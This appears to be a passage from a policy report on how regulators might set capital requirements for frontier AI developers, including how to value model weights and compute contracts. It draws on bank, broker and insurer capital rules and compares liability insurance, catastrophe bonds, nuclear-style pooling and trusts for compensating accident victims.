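| Loss | 78% | 90% |
| Time taken | About a year | One step, by assumption |

Merrill's losses came in several write-downs, and it sold $8.5 billion of new shares at the time of the Lone Star deal. These kept it going for a few weeks, until Bank of America agreed to buy it in September. D would have less time if its loss came all at once, though a court would take longer to decide a lawsuit over an accident than lenders take to withdraw their money from a bank.

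Unlike model weights, mortgage securities could often return much more than the crisis price to a patient owner, because homeowners kept making payments. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that triple-A mortgage securities issued without government backing had lost only 2.3% on average by the end of 2013, much less than their prices had fallen in the panic. Weights lose half their value every nine months even when nothing goes wrong, so D could not wait five years for buyers to return. Banks also pushed mortgage security prices down further by selling similar holdings at the same time. D has the only copy of its weights for sale, and its problem is a shortage of buyers.

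### The case against worrying about sudden losses

Large developers can reasonably reply, based on the evidence so far, that they sell several models and a fault in one need not spread to the others. Anthropic kept its main business running in June, and its revenue continued to grow fast in the next quarter. But having several models offers less protection than it appears to when customers move to the newest ones within months. Developers can also depend heavily on a few customers. According to the Los Angeles Times, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts.

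Capital markets have also stayed open in bad weeks. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that prospective buyers cut their estimates of Anthropic's value from as much as $2 trillion in early October to $1.2–1.3 trillion in November, after a briefing on its finances and a 6.4% one-day fall in the Nasdaq 100 index. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell for a sixth straight session on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Anthropic still sold its shares above the initial price range. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that about half of the institutions that applied for shares received none.

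The underwriters, the banks that ran the sale, then bought another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November. At $83 each, that added $12.2 billion before fees. A developer that can raise this much in a falling market can replace a lot of lost capital. The money it has already raised also counts as capital, whatever happens to its weights.

But Anthropic raised the money before any disaster of its own. Investors were buying a share of its future models, and a serious accident would cast doubt on those models. Interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes lists ways such a failure could hurt investors, including legal liability, tighter regulation, slower releases and damage to customers' trust. These could all happen within the same few weeks. Investors' willingness to buy in November is therefore good evidence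 of how they would act in an ordinary slump, but weak evidence of how they would act after an accident.

The strongest fact on the developers' side is that no frontier developer has lost its value overnight. The record is short, however. Counting five leading developers over the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT gives about 20 developer-years without such an event. If the yearly chance for each were 5%, and the developers' risks were independent, the probability of seeing none would be

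e^(−0.05 × 20) = 37%

Even if such an event had a 15% chance of happening each year, about one record in twenty of this length would contain none. The record is therefore good evidence that these events aren't common, but it is not enough to tell whether the risk is 5% a year or 0.1%.

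## How financial regulators treat assets without a reliable price

Banks, brokers and insurers have long held assets that are hard to value, and their regulators have had to decide how much of each asset counts toward capital. Their techniques range from ignoring an asset to taking a fixed percentage off its price.

Most bank rules start with the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities then write into law. The standards work through a ratio:

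capital ratio = capital that counts ÷ risk-weighted assets

Regulators multiply each asset's value by a risk weight that reflects how risky they consider it. Core capital, which is mostly shareholders' money, must be at least 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. Total capital, which also includes some long-term debt that absorbs losses when a bank fails, must be at least 8%. A $100 million loan with a weight of 100% therefore requires $8 million of total capital. If regulators distrust an asset, they can deduct it from capital or raise its risk weight.

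### Deducting the asset

The Basel Committee's *CAP30 Regulatory adjustments* (2019) requires banks to subtract goodwill and almost all other intangible assets from core capital. Goodwill is what a buyer paid for a company beyond the fair value of its identifiable net assets. When the Committee consulted on the rule in 2009, it said that intangibles might be worth nothing in a crisis. It also wanted to stop banks from inflating their capital through takeovers. AI developers could inflate their capital in the same way, because a takeover brings weights onto the books at fair value, and deducting the weights would cancel the increase in capital.

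Several of the other deductions concern assets that resemble an AI developer's:

- A bank that sells a pool of loans may record a gain today because it expects to earn a margin on them for years. It must deduct that gain, which is the same kind of estimate as the $60 billion that Developer D's managers put on their weights.
- Past losses can reduce a bank's future tax bills, but only if it makes profits again. A bank must deduct this tax asset in full, and a developer with years of losses could have a large one.
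- A surplus in the staff pension fund doesn't count unless the bank can show its supervisor that it could withdraw the money easily and promptly.
- If a bank's own debts fall in value because it has become more likely to fail, it must ignore the gain. A developer would get a similar gain by discounting its computing payments at its own rising borrowing rate.

Deduction is simple and leaves managers little room to argue about value, but it depends on how accountants classify the asset. The Committee tells banks not to deduct the right to use a leased asset if the asset itself is tangible. The right to use leased chips would therefore count toward capital under the bank rules, even if the lease had become far too expensive.

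### Software that counts for three years

American banks don't class software as an intangible asset, so they don't deduct it, as the accounting firm Mazars' *Changing prudential treatment for software in the EU and the UK* explains. European banks did have to deduct it, and argued that this put them at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2176* (2020) gave them partial credit. A bank now writes software off over its accounting life or three years, whichever is shorter, and counts what is left:

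countable value = cost × (1 − time in use ÷ write-off period)

Suppose a bank spends €90 million on software that its accountants expect to last six years.

| Time in use | Value in the accounts, € million | Amount that counts as capital, € million |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet in use | 90 | 0 |
| First day | 90 | 90 |
| One year | 75 | 60 |
| Two years | 60 | 30 |
| Three years | 45 | 0 |

The case for the rule is that software is useful to a bank that stays in business, and that a full deduction penalises investment in technology. But the evidence on failed banks is less favourable. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the rule, looked at past transactions and found no type of software that was more likely than others to escape a write-off. When software did keep some value, the buyer of the bank typically used it for one to three years while moving the customers to its own systems.

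The EBA first proposed a two-year prudential amortisation period for software, then chose three years because of stakeholder feedback, according to its *Final draft RTS on prudential treatment of software assets*. Three years is the top of the range in the EBA's own evidence. That evidence also measures how long buyers used the software rather than what they would have paid for it.

Britain's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA, 2020), confirmed that the new treatment applied in Britain from 23 December 2020, but it found no credible evidence that software would absorb losses in a crisis and restored the full deduction from January 2022. Britain revoked its copy of the European Commission's regulation two years later. The dispute continues, and Sekeris (2026) argues in *How Basel can resolve the controversy on software capital charges* that regulators should stop tying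 capital to accounting treatment, so that capital rules support banks' technological resilience.

The Commission expected banks to look for ways around the rule. A bank must write off upgrades separately from the original program, so improving old software does not restart its three years. If a bank buys software from another company in its group, the three years start when that company began writing the software off. A regulator would need similar provisions for AI developers because they often release updated versions of the same model. Three years would also be too long for weights. At a continuous decline rate of 0.90 a year, weights keep 41% of their earning power after one year and 17% after two, whereas under the EU schedule 67% and 33% of their cost would still count.

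### Mortgage servicing rights

American banks often sell the mortgages they make but keep the job of collecting the payments, for a fee. The right to those future fees is a mortgage servicing asset. Its value depends on forecasts, because the fees stop when a homeowner refinances or defaults.

The Basel standard lets these rights count up to 10% of a bank's core capital. Together with two other doubtful items, certain tax assets and large stakes in other financial firms, they may make up no more than 15%. A bank with €85 million of other core capital can therefore count at most €15 million of the three combined. The part that counts has a risk weight of 250%, so $100 million of servicing rights needs

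$100 million × 2.5 × 0.08 = $20 million

of total capital. A deduction would cost the bank the full $100 million.

The United States adopted these limits in 2013 and later raised the limit on servicing rights to 25% for all but the largest banks. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026) proposed ending the deduction for all banks and keeping only the 250% weight. The regulators argued that the deduction discourages banks from servicing mortgages on an efficient scale. Servicing rights also tend to gain value when interest rates rise, because fewer people refinance, and this offsets losses on other assets. But they acknowledged that refinancing or defaults can quickly erode the rights' value, and that banks may struggle to realise it in bad conditions. They asked whether to keep some limit, such as 100% of core capital.

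The evidence on the old rule's effects comes mainly from its critics. In a speech summarised by the law firm Orrick (2026), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, partly blamed the 2013 rules for the fall in banks' share of mortgage servicing rights, from 95% of mortgage balances in 2008 to 45% in 2023. But banks' share of new mortgages fell from about 60% to 35% over the same period, so they would have had fewer rights to keep under any rule. The two declines may be connected, since lending is less attractive to a bank that can't keep the servicing.

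Much of the mortgage servicing moved to companies outside the bank capital rules. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators, warned in 2024 that those companies could struggle to keep operating in a downturn. The capital rule may therefore have made banks safer while shifting the same risk to weaker firms.

As of December 2026, the change is not final. Schroeder (2026), in *Bowman*, reports that Bowman expects the Federal Reserve to vote on the wider package of rules this month. Wolak (2026), in *Banking, housing finance groups urge Basel III capital rule changes*, reports that industry groups also raised concerns about the 250% weight and wanted the rules to start no earlier than 2028.

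### Valuing with 90% confidence

The EU's prudent valuation rule, detailed in Delegated Regulation 2016/101, applies to positions that banks carry at fair value. Fair value is roughly the middle of the range of likely sale prices, so a bank might well receive less. The bank must therefore estimate a price it is 90% confident of getting or beating, and deduct the difference between that price and fair value from its core capital.

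Suppose a bank holds a rarely traded bond and considers ten sale prices equally likely, in € million:

91, 94, 96, 98, 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 107

The average of the ten prices is €100 million, which the bank reports as the bond's fair value. Nine of the ten are €94 million or more, so the prudent value is €94 million and the bank deducts €6 million. The bank would deduct more for a bond with the same average price but a wider range of likely prices.

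If a large bank can't estimate the 90% price, it must use a fallback formula, which for assets other than derivatives is

deduction = unrealised profit + 25% × (fair value − unrealised profit)

If the bank had bought the bond for €90 million, it would deduct

€10 million + 0.25 × €90 million = €32.5 million

The formula excludes the bank's unrealised gains and counts only three quarters of what it paid for the asset. If a developer trained its own weights and recorded them at zero, their whole valuation would be an unrealised gain, so none of it would count.

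Banks don't deduct the full amount for every position, because their valuations are unlikely to all be wrong at once. For the main kinds of uncertainty, the rule normally halves the total. When markets became volatile in 2020, the EU temporarily raised this reduction from half to 66% to keep banks lending. That cut the deductions by about a third and weakened the rule in the uncertain conditions it was written for.

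### Haircuts for brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) net capital rule, Rule 15c3-1, requires brokers to hold enough assets that they could quickly turn into cash. The rule took its modern form in 1975, after many brokers failed at the end of the 1960s. A broker subtracts its debts and everything it can't readily sell from its assets, then deducts a fixed percentage, called a haircut, from the value of the remaining securities.

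Suppose a small broker has $21 million of assets and owes $10 million.

| Asset | Value, $ million | Haircut | Counts for, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bills due within three months | 3 | 0% | 3.0 |
| Widely traded shares | 10 | 15% | 8.5 |
| Shares with only one or two dealers making a market | 5 | 40% | 3.0 |
| Shares in a private company | 2 | 100% | 0 |
| Office furniture | 1 | 100% | 0 |
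| **Total** | **21** | | **14.5** |

The firm's capital is $11 million by ordinary accounting and $4.5 million under the rule, before any extra charge for large single holdings. The haircut is larger for assets with fewer buyers, and the rule involves no estimate of what the private shares might eventually be worth.

A fixed haircut can still be too small. On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6%, more than the 15% haircut.

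In 2004 the SEC let the largest brokers replace most haircuts with their own risk models if their parent companies accepted its supervision. Five investment banks joined the programme. By the end of September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to be taken over, and Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The role of the 2004 change is disputed, since some of the five had borrowed as heavily in the 1990s. But the SEC's inspector general found that Bear Stearns was meeting the programme's capital and liquidity requirements when it collapsed, so they were too weak.

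Customers of Lehman's American broker eventually recovered all of the roughly $106 billion they were owed. This was probably due more to a separate rule that makes brokers keep customers' property apart from their own than to the haircuts.

### Crypto-assets

Bitcoin has a market price every second, so the difficulty is that the price may not last. The Basel Committee (2024) requires banks to screen crypto-assets continually to decide which rules apply. Tokens that represent ordinary assets such as bonds can get roughly the same treatment as those assets. Unbacked tokens such as bitcoin belong to a second group, and those in it that fail further tests of market depth get a risk weight of 1,250%. For a €10 million holding:

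€10 million × 12.5 × 0.08 = €10 million

The bank must hold capital equal to the whole amount, so the token could fall to zero without harming depositors. At higher capital ratios, the charge exceeds any possible loss. A bank that aims for total capital of 12%, for example, would need €15 million against a €10 million token holding. Banks must also keep their holdings of the second group of assets below 2% of their main loss-absorbing capital, and generally below 1%.

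The standard's official start date was 1 January 2026. Before then, the Basel Committee (2025) agreed to speed up a review of parts of the text. In September 2026 the review was still under way and the Committee expected to give an update by the end of the year, according to Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026). So there is little evidence yet of how the charge works in practice.

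### Assets that insurers may not count

American states regulate insurers with their own accounting system, which classes an asset as non-admitted if the insurer could not use it to pay policyholders. Furniture, prepaid expenses and most software are non-admitted. Computer equipment and operating systems are admitted only up to 3% of the insurer's capital, and goodwill from acquisitions only up to 10%. Under the 3% limit, most of a developer's chips would not count, although they are tangible and other companies could use them.

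Life insurers used assets that the regulatory system excluded by transferring obligations to reinsurers they owned in states or countries with looser rules. Some of these reinsurers backed the obligations with guarantees from the insurer's parent company. The economists Ralph Koijen and Motohiro Yogo found that obligations transferred to such reinsurers grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012.

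Regulators also made exceptions under pressure. In early 2009 the national association of state insurance regulators declined an industry request for capital relief, but several states then let individual life insurers count more of their tax assets toward capital.

### Promises that have not become debts

A bank that promises a company a $100 million credit line has lent nothing yet, but it may have to. Regulators multiply the unused amount by a credit conversion factor, which is meant to reflect how much the customer is likely to draw, and then apply the usual risk weight. For an ordinary commitment, Basel's factor is 40%. If the customer's risk weight is 100%, the bank needs

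$100 million × 0.40 × 1.00 × 0.08 = $3.2 million

The first Basel agreement, of 1988, required no capital for undrawn credit commitments of up to a year, so banks wrote credit lines that lasted 364 days. Before 2007 they also set up separate companies to hold mortgage securities and other loans, and promised to support these companies if investors stopped lending. Banks needed little capital for these promises. The economists Viral Acharya, Philipp Schnabl and Gustavo Suarez found that the banks bore most of the losses in the crisis, and outside investors bore very few.

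American banks currently need no capital for credit lines that they can cancel at any time, such as unused credit card limits. The 2026 proposals would count 10% of the unused amount when setting capital requirements. Regulators argue that banks may not cancel these lines in a crisis because they want to keep their customers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Banks to make final push on capital rule changes*. The banks call the change unjustified.

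A developer with idle capacity and falling revenue would have a strong reason to cancel a cancellable computing contract. But it would probably keep the contract while it still hoped to recover, so a regulator shouldn't assume that it would give notice immediately.

A take-or-pay minimum needs a factor of 100%, because the developer owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. The risk weight is harder to adapt. When a bank honours a credit line, it receives a loan that the customer may not repay. When a developer honours a computing contract, it receives capacity, so it loses only the amount by which its payment exceeds what the capacity is worth. Counting the whole payment as a loss would usually be too harsh, but counting none of it would repeat the mistake regulators made with 364-day credit lines.

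Firms can also change their positions around reporting dates. Lehman used short-term transactions to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008. The largest banks face an extra capital charge based on their size and complexity, and some cut back certain activities at year-end to lower it. The Basel Committee (2026) adopted final measures against this practice in October. A developer could similarly delay signing a large contract until the day after its capital was measured.

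### Where AI developers differ

Financial regulators mostly count less of an asset toward a firm's capital as doubt about its value increases, rather than trying to determine what it is worth. A firm that wants to count more must prove that it should be allowed to. For example, a bank can count its pension surplus only if it shows that it could withdraw the money. The main exceptions, for software and servicing rights, came after industries argued that the rules were holding back useful activity.

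This caution has relatively little effect on a bank, because most of its assets are loans and securities. At Developer D, weights and data would make up $68 billion of the managers' $98 billion valuation. Applying the 15% limit on doubtful items to D would exclude most of what its managers consider valuable.

Regulators count only assets that a bank or broker can sell quickly, largely because its depositors or customers can all ask for their money at once. AI developers take no deposits, so a regulator could allow them more time for a sale than the SEC does, though the extra time would help little with model weights.

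Financial regulators also have more evidence. The EBA could examine what happened to software after takeovers, and the SEC could set its haircuts from decades of share prices. No frontier developer has failed and sold its weights, so any percentage set for weights would be a guess. That favours starting near zero and giving more credit if a market develops.

Risk weights are harder to apply to AI developers. They are based on the assumption that a bank's risk comes mainly from its assets, so a bank with more loans needs more capital. An AI developer's largest losses may come from the harm its models do to other people, and those losses don't grow in proportion to its assets. Under a risk-weighted ratio, a company with few assets and a dangerous model would need very little capital. A regulator could use the techniques to decide what counts toward a developer's capital requirement but would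 need another basis for setting the amount.

The bank rules also deal poorly with an asset that loses its value in the same event that creates the claim. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026) describes a plan to replace value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. Basel's version averages the worst 2.5% of outcomes. The event that hits D's weights has a 0.2% chance of occurring in any ten trading days, so it accounts for about 8% of those worst cases, and a 90% loss would add only about seven percentage points to the measure.

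## Comparing capital rules on one developer

Developer D has $50 billion of cash and chips and owes $20 billion, so it has $30 billion of capital, excluding its model weights and training data. Its regulator requires $50 billion. Whether D complies depends on how much of the weights and data the rule lets it count, and the techniques that financial regulators use for hard-to-price assets lead to opposite conclusions.

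| How the rule treats weights and data | Amount that counts, $ billion | D's capital, $ billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' values | 68 | 98 | Over by 48 |
| 50% haircut on managers' values | 34 | 64 | Over by 14 |
| 90% haircut on managers' values | 6.8 | 36.8 | Short by 13.2 |
| Book values | 1 | 31 | Short by 19 |
| Full deduction | 0 | 30 | Short by 20 |

With a haircut of h, D's capital is

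capital = $30 billion + (1 − h) × $68 billion

so D passes with any haircut below about 71%. The result also depends on the managers' forecast. If the model's margin shrinks at a yearly rate of 1.90 instead of 0.90, the weights are worth $30 billion, a 50% haircut leaves $19 billion of weights and data, and D's capital is $49 billion. It then just fails a rule that it had passed comfortably.

Using book values and using full deduction now give almost the same capital figure for D. A takeover could raise the book-value figure to $98 billion and leave the full-deduction figure at $30 billion, even though D could pay victims no more than before.

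### Charging for the computing contracts

All five rules leave out D's contracts to buy at least $40 billion of computing capacity a year. A regulator could subtract from D's capital, in advance, what those contracts would lose in a chosen bad case. If the market price of compute fell 30%, they would lose $45.5 billion, and subtracting that would lower D's capital under full deduction to −$15.5 billion.

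D could meet the requirement only by selling new shares or keeping future profits, because borrowing adds as much debt as cash. The next table gives the extra funds D would need under each rule. It also gives what victims would collect if an accident led to a $50 billion judgment and compute prices fell by 30% at the same time. It assumes that D holds the extra funds in cash, that the chips sell at their stated value, that the weights and data sell for nothing, and that lenders, victims and suppliers rank equally. Their claims total $115.5 billion, so

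victims collect = $50 billion × ($50 billion + extra funds) ÷ $115.5 billion

| Rule, $ billion | Extra funds, contracts ignored | Victims collect | Extra funds, contracts charged | Victims collect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers' values | 0 | 21.6 | 0 | 21.6 |
| 50% haircut | 0 | 21.6 | 31.5 | 35.3 |
| 90% haircut | 13.2 | 27.4 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Book values | 19 | 29.9 | 64.5 | 49.6 |
| Full deduction | 20 | 30.3 | 65.5 | 50.0 |

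If the regulator ignored the contracts, D would pass with the managers' values or a 50% haircut, and there would be no warning before the joint shock. The other three rules would show a shortfall beforehand, but the funds they require would still leave about $20 billion of victims' losses uncovered. If the regulator also required capital against the contracts, D would pass only with the managers' values, by $2.5 billion.

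The extra funds would still belong to D's shareholders, so the cost to D is the gap between the return investors want and the return the cash earns. If investors want 10% and the cash earns 4%, D loses 6% a year, or $1.2 billion on $20 billion and $3.9 billion on $65.5 billion. A company whose managers expect $60 billion a year from its current model could afford either cost. A developer that loses money might not find investors at any price.

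A 30% price fall is not extreme, since H100 rents fell by more than 75% between early 2024 and late 2025, though D could fairly object that it would be paying every year for a fall that may never come. D could also reduce the charge by changing its contracts. If it could cancel half of them on 90 days' notice, the charge would be about $24 billion, and the extra funds under full deduction would fall from $65.5 billion to about $44 billion. Suppliers would want a higher price for that right, and D's managers would have a reason to compare that price with the cost of the extra capital before signing.

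### Who should make the estimate?

D's managers know the business best and gain the most from a high valuation. Auditors could check their work, but the sales evidence on how fast models lose revenue supports values for D's weights anywhere from $18 billion to $80 billion, so an auditor could honestly approve a figure at either end. With a 50% haircut, D would have between $43 billion and $74 billion of capital.

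If D hires its own valuer, it could look for one who will value its assets more generously. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects to bills that would let developers choose and pay the private bodies that certify their safety. He compares those bodies to credit-rating agencies before 2008, which competed for the business of the companies whose securities they rated. Weil is writing about safety audits, but a valuer hired by D would face the same pressure.

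A regulator's table avoids both problems by fixing the percentage in advance. The usual objection is that officials understand AI less well than the laboratories do and that a fixed rule cannot keep up. This is a serious problem for a table of safety standards, but it matters less for a table of haircuts, where the percentages only have to be low enough and hard to manipulate. Developers would still try to move assets into better rows, for example by presenting an update as a new model. Much of the appeal of a full deduction is that it has no better rows.

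D has to supply the quantities, prices and exit terms of its computing contracts, but the regulator can take the market price from published rental indexes. The indexes give different prices, so the regulator should choose one before it sees which is more favourable to D.

### Do strict rules favour the largest companies?

Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon own enough outside AI that they could probably meet a $50 billion requirement even if their weights were valued at zero. A specialist developer such as D would have to raise money. Trout expects a similar effect if lawmakers require insurance but accept pure captives, which are insurance subsidiaries that cover only their parent company. The largest firms would insure themselves and smaller developers would struggle to find cover, which Trout thinks would severely undermine competition.

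The defense of strict rules, that large companies pass because they can pay, holds only if victims can reach the parent company's money. Companies can put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets of its own, so a regulator should count the parent's assets only if the parent has guaranteed the subsidiary's debts.

The effect on small developers is harder to defend. Mistral, valued at about $6 billion in Trout's figures, could never meet a flat $50 billion requirement, however harmless its models were. For insurance, Trout proposes scaling the required cover to a developer's activity. A capital rule could do the same, or it could depend on the results of dangerous-capability tests. Even then, a specialist developer with a dangerous model and little money would have a strong reason to sell itself to a larger company. I don't see a way to remove that pressure without letting firms run risks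 they can't pay for.

### Raising capital in a slump

A rule can make a slump worse if it demands the most money when money is hardest to raise. Suppose compute prices fall by 30% and D's contracts lose $45.5 billion. If the regulator then charges for a further 30% fall from the new price, D needs capital for another loss of

$28 billion × 0.30 × 3.791 = $31.8 billion

D would have to either sell shares while investors were fleeing AI companies, or stop training models and cut spending on staff, including safety staff.

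The regulator can avoid much of this by treating the original charge as a buffer. D builds up the $45.5 billion while prices are high, and when they fall, the real loss replaces the charge instead of adding to it, so D's counted capital stays the same. But D then enters the next stage of the slump without a buffer, so the regulator needs a timetable for rebuilding it. Regulators are also tempted to release buffers too early, because companies will say that the slump has begun.

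Full deduction would give D a reason to sell copies of its model if it ran short of capital, because the weights it keeps count for nothing while cash from licensing them counts in full. Selling to a buyer with weak security would make theft of the weights more likely. A full-deduction rule would therefore need to exclude the proceeds from capital or require permission for the sale.

### Could the share price be the measure?

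Instead of using a listed developer's accounts, a regulator could require a minimum stock market value. Investors update the price every day, consider assets that accountants leave out, and lose money when they are wrong. The price also reflects the computing contracts, which none of the five rules covers.

But the event that cuts the value of the weights also cuts the share price. A developer's market value can also move by hundreds of billions of dollars overnight, as Anthropic's did, without any change in what victims could collect. D could turn a high share price into cash by issuing shares before an accident, as supporters might point out. But afterwards, if D's business were worth only $40 billion without the judgment, nobody would put in $50 billion to pay it, because even the whole company would be worth less than that.

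D's share price would work better as a warning signal than as a measure of capital. A regulator could order a review, or stop D from paying dividends, if D's shares fell by a set percentage in a month. A false alarm would do little harm, whereas a wrong measure of capital could leave victims unpaid. The rule would not work for private companies such as OpenAI, which have no daily share price.

### Liability insurance

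Other arrangements back D's liabilities with somebody else's money, or with money D has already set aside, so nobody has to value the weights. Weil wants the government to require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess D, set a premium and keep monitoring, because it would lose money if it misjudged the risk. It could make cover conditional on D fixing a safety problem. Policies would run for a year, and a new frontier training run or a release of weights would trigger a fresh assessment. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Checking solvency would be much easier than valuing D, because insurers hold mostly bonds and other assets with market prices.

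Insurers offer only small amounts of cover for AI risks. The reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy for errors by AI models with a $50 million limit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report. The head of a specialist AI insurer told the Journal that the leading developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, though one source put the figure much lower. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

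Insurers told Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6–10% of the limit. He expects coverage to be unavailable much beyond $500 million. D would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for a $300 million policy, which would cover 0.6% of the $50 billion judgment.

Insurers are cautious partly because many claims could arrive together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a fault in a widely used model, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030, but only if insurers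 first build shared incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

Insurers are excluding generative AI from some ordinary business policies. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative-AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Where an exclusion applies, the business that used D's model may have no cover for a victim's claim either, which makes D's own ability to pay more important.

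Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, cover only named catastrophic risks and require policies of at least about $2 billion. He would bar pure captives and push the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own. If they refused, the government would force insurers to offer joint cover at a higher price. A $2 billion policy would cover only 4% of the judgment against D. Weil accepts that insurance cannot cover the worst cases. An insurer is as judgment-proof as the developer for losses larger than it can pay, and its premium will not reflect the risk of those losses.

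### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for AI developers. Investors would pay into a separate company, which would hold the money in safe, liquid assets and put it towards the damage if a defined AI disaster happened. D would pay the investors a yearly return.

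The article assumes that a disaster would cost investors 2% of the fund a year on average, and that they would want four to six times that amount again for taking such an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million. The article suggests a fund of $3 billion to $5 billion within some years. At the same ratio of payments to cover, $5 billion of cover for D alone would cost $500 million to $700 million a year and pay a tenth of the judgment.

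Unlike D's weights, the collateral behind these bonds keeps its value after an accident. However, the accident would probably also sink AI shares, so investors would lose on the bonds at a bad time and may demand a higher return. Defining the disaster that triggers payment is also difficult. Waiting for a court award is accurate but slow, while a measurable trigger, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to resources, pays quickly but may miss the accident that happens. Insurers are considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centres, mainly to cover natural disasters (Singh, *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds*), so those bonds would not help D's victims.

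### Shared liability and the nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a promise by competitors to pay for one another's accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each plant must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, from the agency that licenses reactors, puts the average premium at about $1.5 million a site in 2025, or 0.3% of the cover. If damages exceed $500 million, the operators of all 95 participating reactors pay up to about $158 million for each reactor:

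95 × $158 million = $15.0 billion

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the total at about $16.3 billion, including the first layer and a 5% surcharge. Operators must waive most of their legal defences after a severe release, and in return the law caps their liability at that total. Congress decides what to do about any damages above the cap.

The record is encouraging but limited. Insurers paid about $71 million over the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and no accident has reached the second layer. If one did, operators would owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage, about twice the American limit of $47.8 billion for a three-reactor accident.

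Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would go further than the second nuclear layer by making the other developers pay whatever the one at fault could not. Each firm's share would depend on its riskiness, estimated from measures such as computing power and revenue. In the joint shock, D leaves about $28 billion of its victims' claims unpaid. Four other developers with equal shares would owe $7 billion each, which Anthropic could easily pay from its cash.

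One objection is that D would take less care if its rivals paid for its accidents. Friedman's main answer is to make the rivals pay only after D has run out of money, as American states do when an insurer fails. He adds that the rivals would have a reason to watch D closely. Because bankrupting D might hand its staff and technology to a less careful company, he suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to D in exceptional cases.

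A pool of AI developers would be weaker than the nuclear one because it would have far fewer members. With $500 million of insurance and five developers sharing the rest equally, a $50 billion judgment would cost them $9.9 billion each, more than 60 times the charge for a reactor. An industry-wide slump would weaken every payer at once. D would also owe money for its rivals' accidents, so a capital rule would have to count that obligation against it, as it should the computing contracts.

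Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would copy more of the nuclear law by making the developer alone liable, regardless of fault, up to a cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful. A $200 billion cap would be four times the judgment against D, and far more than any of the arrangements described here would fund.

### Guarantees and set-aside cash

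A guarantee's value depends on how much the guarantor can pay when an accident happens. Broadcom's guarantee for Anthropic's leased chips protects lenders, and no supplier is known to have guaranteed payment to a developer's victims. If D's largest supplier did so, the regulator would have to assess how much of the supplier's own wealth depended on AI.

Cash needs no valuation, but D's other creditors can claim it unless the law keeps it apart. Suppose D puts $20 billion of its existing $40 billion into a trust that only accident victims can draw on. In the joint shock, they take that $20 billion first and share the remaining $30 billion of cash and chips with the lenders and suppliers:

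$20 billion + $30 billion × 30 ÷ 95.5 = $29.4 billion

That is nearly $8 billion more than without the trust, and D has raised no new money. The lenders and suppliers bear the difference and would probably charge D more. D's remaining free cash would cover only six months of computing payments.

According to Insurance Journal, OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive insurer. If D cannot take the money back, a captive can work much like the trust for paying compensation. But it brings in no outside money, and no independent insurer monitors D.

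| Arrangement | Plausible cover for D, $ billion | Left of the $50 billion judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Liability insurance today | Up to 0.5 | 49.5 or more |
| The mandatory policy Trout proposes | 2 | 48 |
| First catastrophe bonds | Up to 0.5 | 49.5 or more |
| Larger catastrophe bond market | 3–5 | 45–47 |
| Pool as large as the American nuclear one | 16.3 | 33.7 |
| Trust holding $20 billion of D's cash | 20 | 30 |

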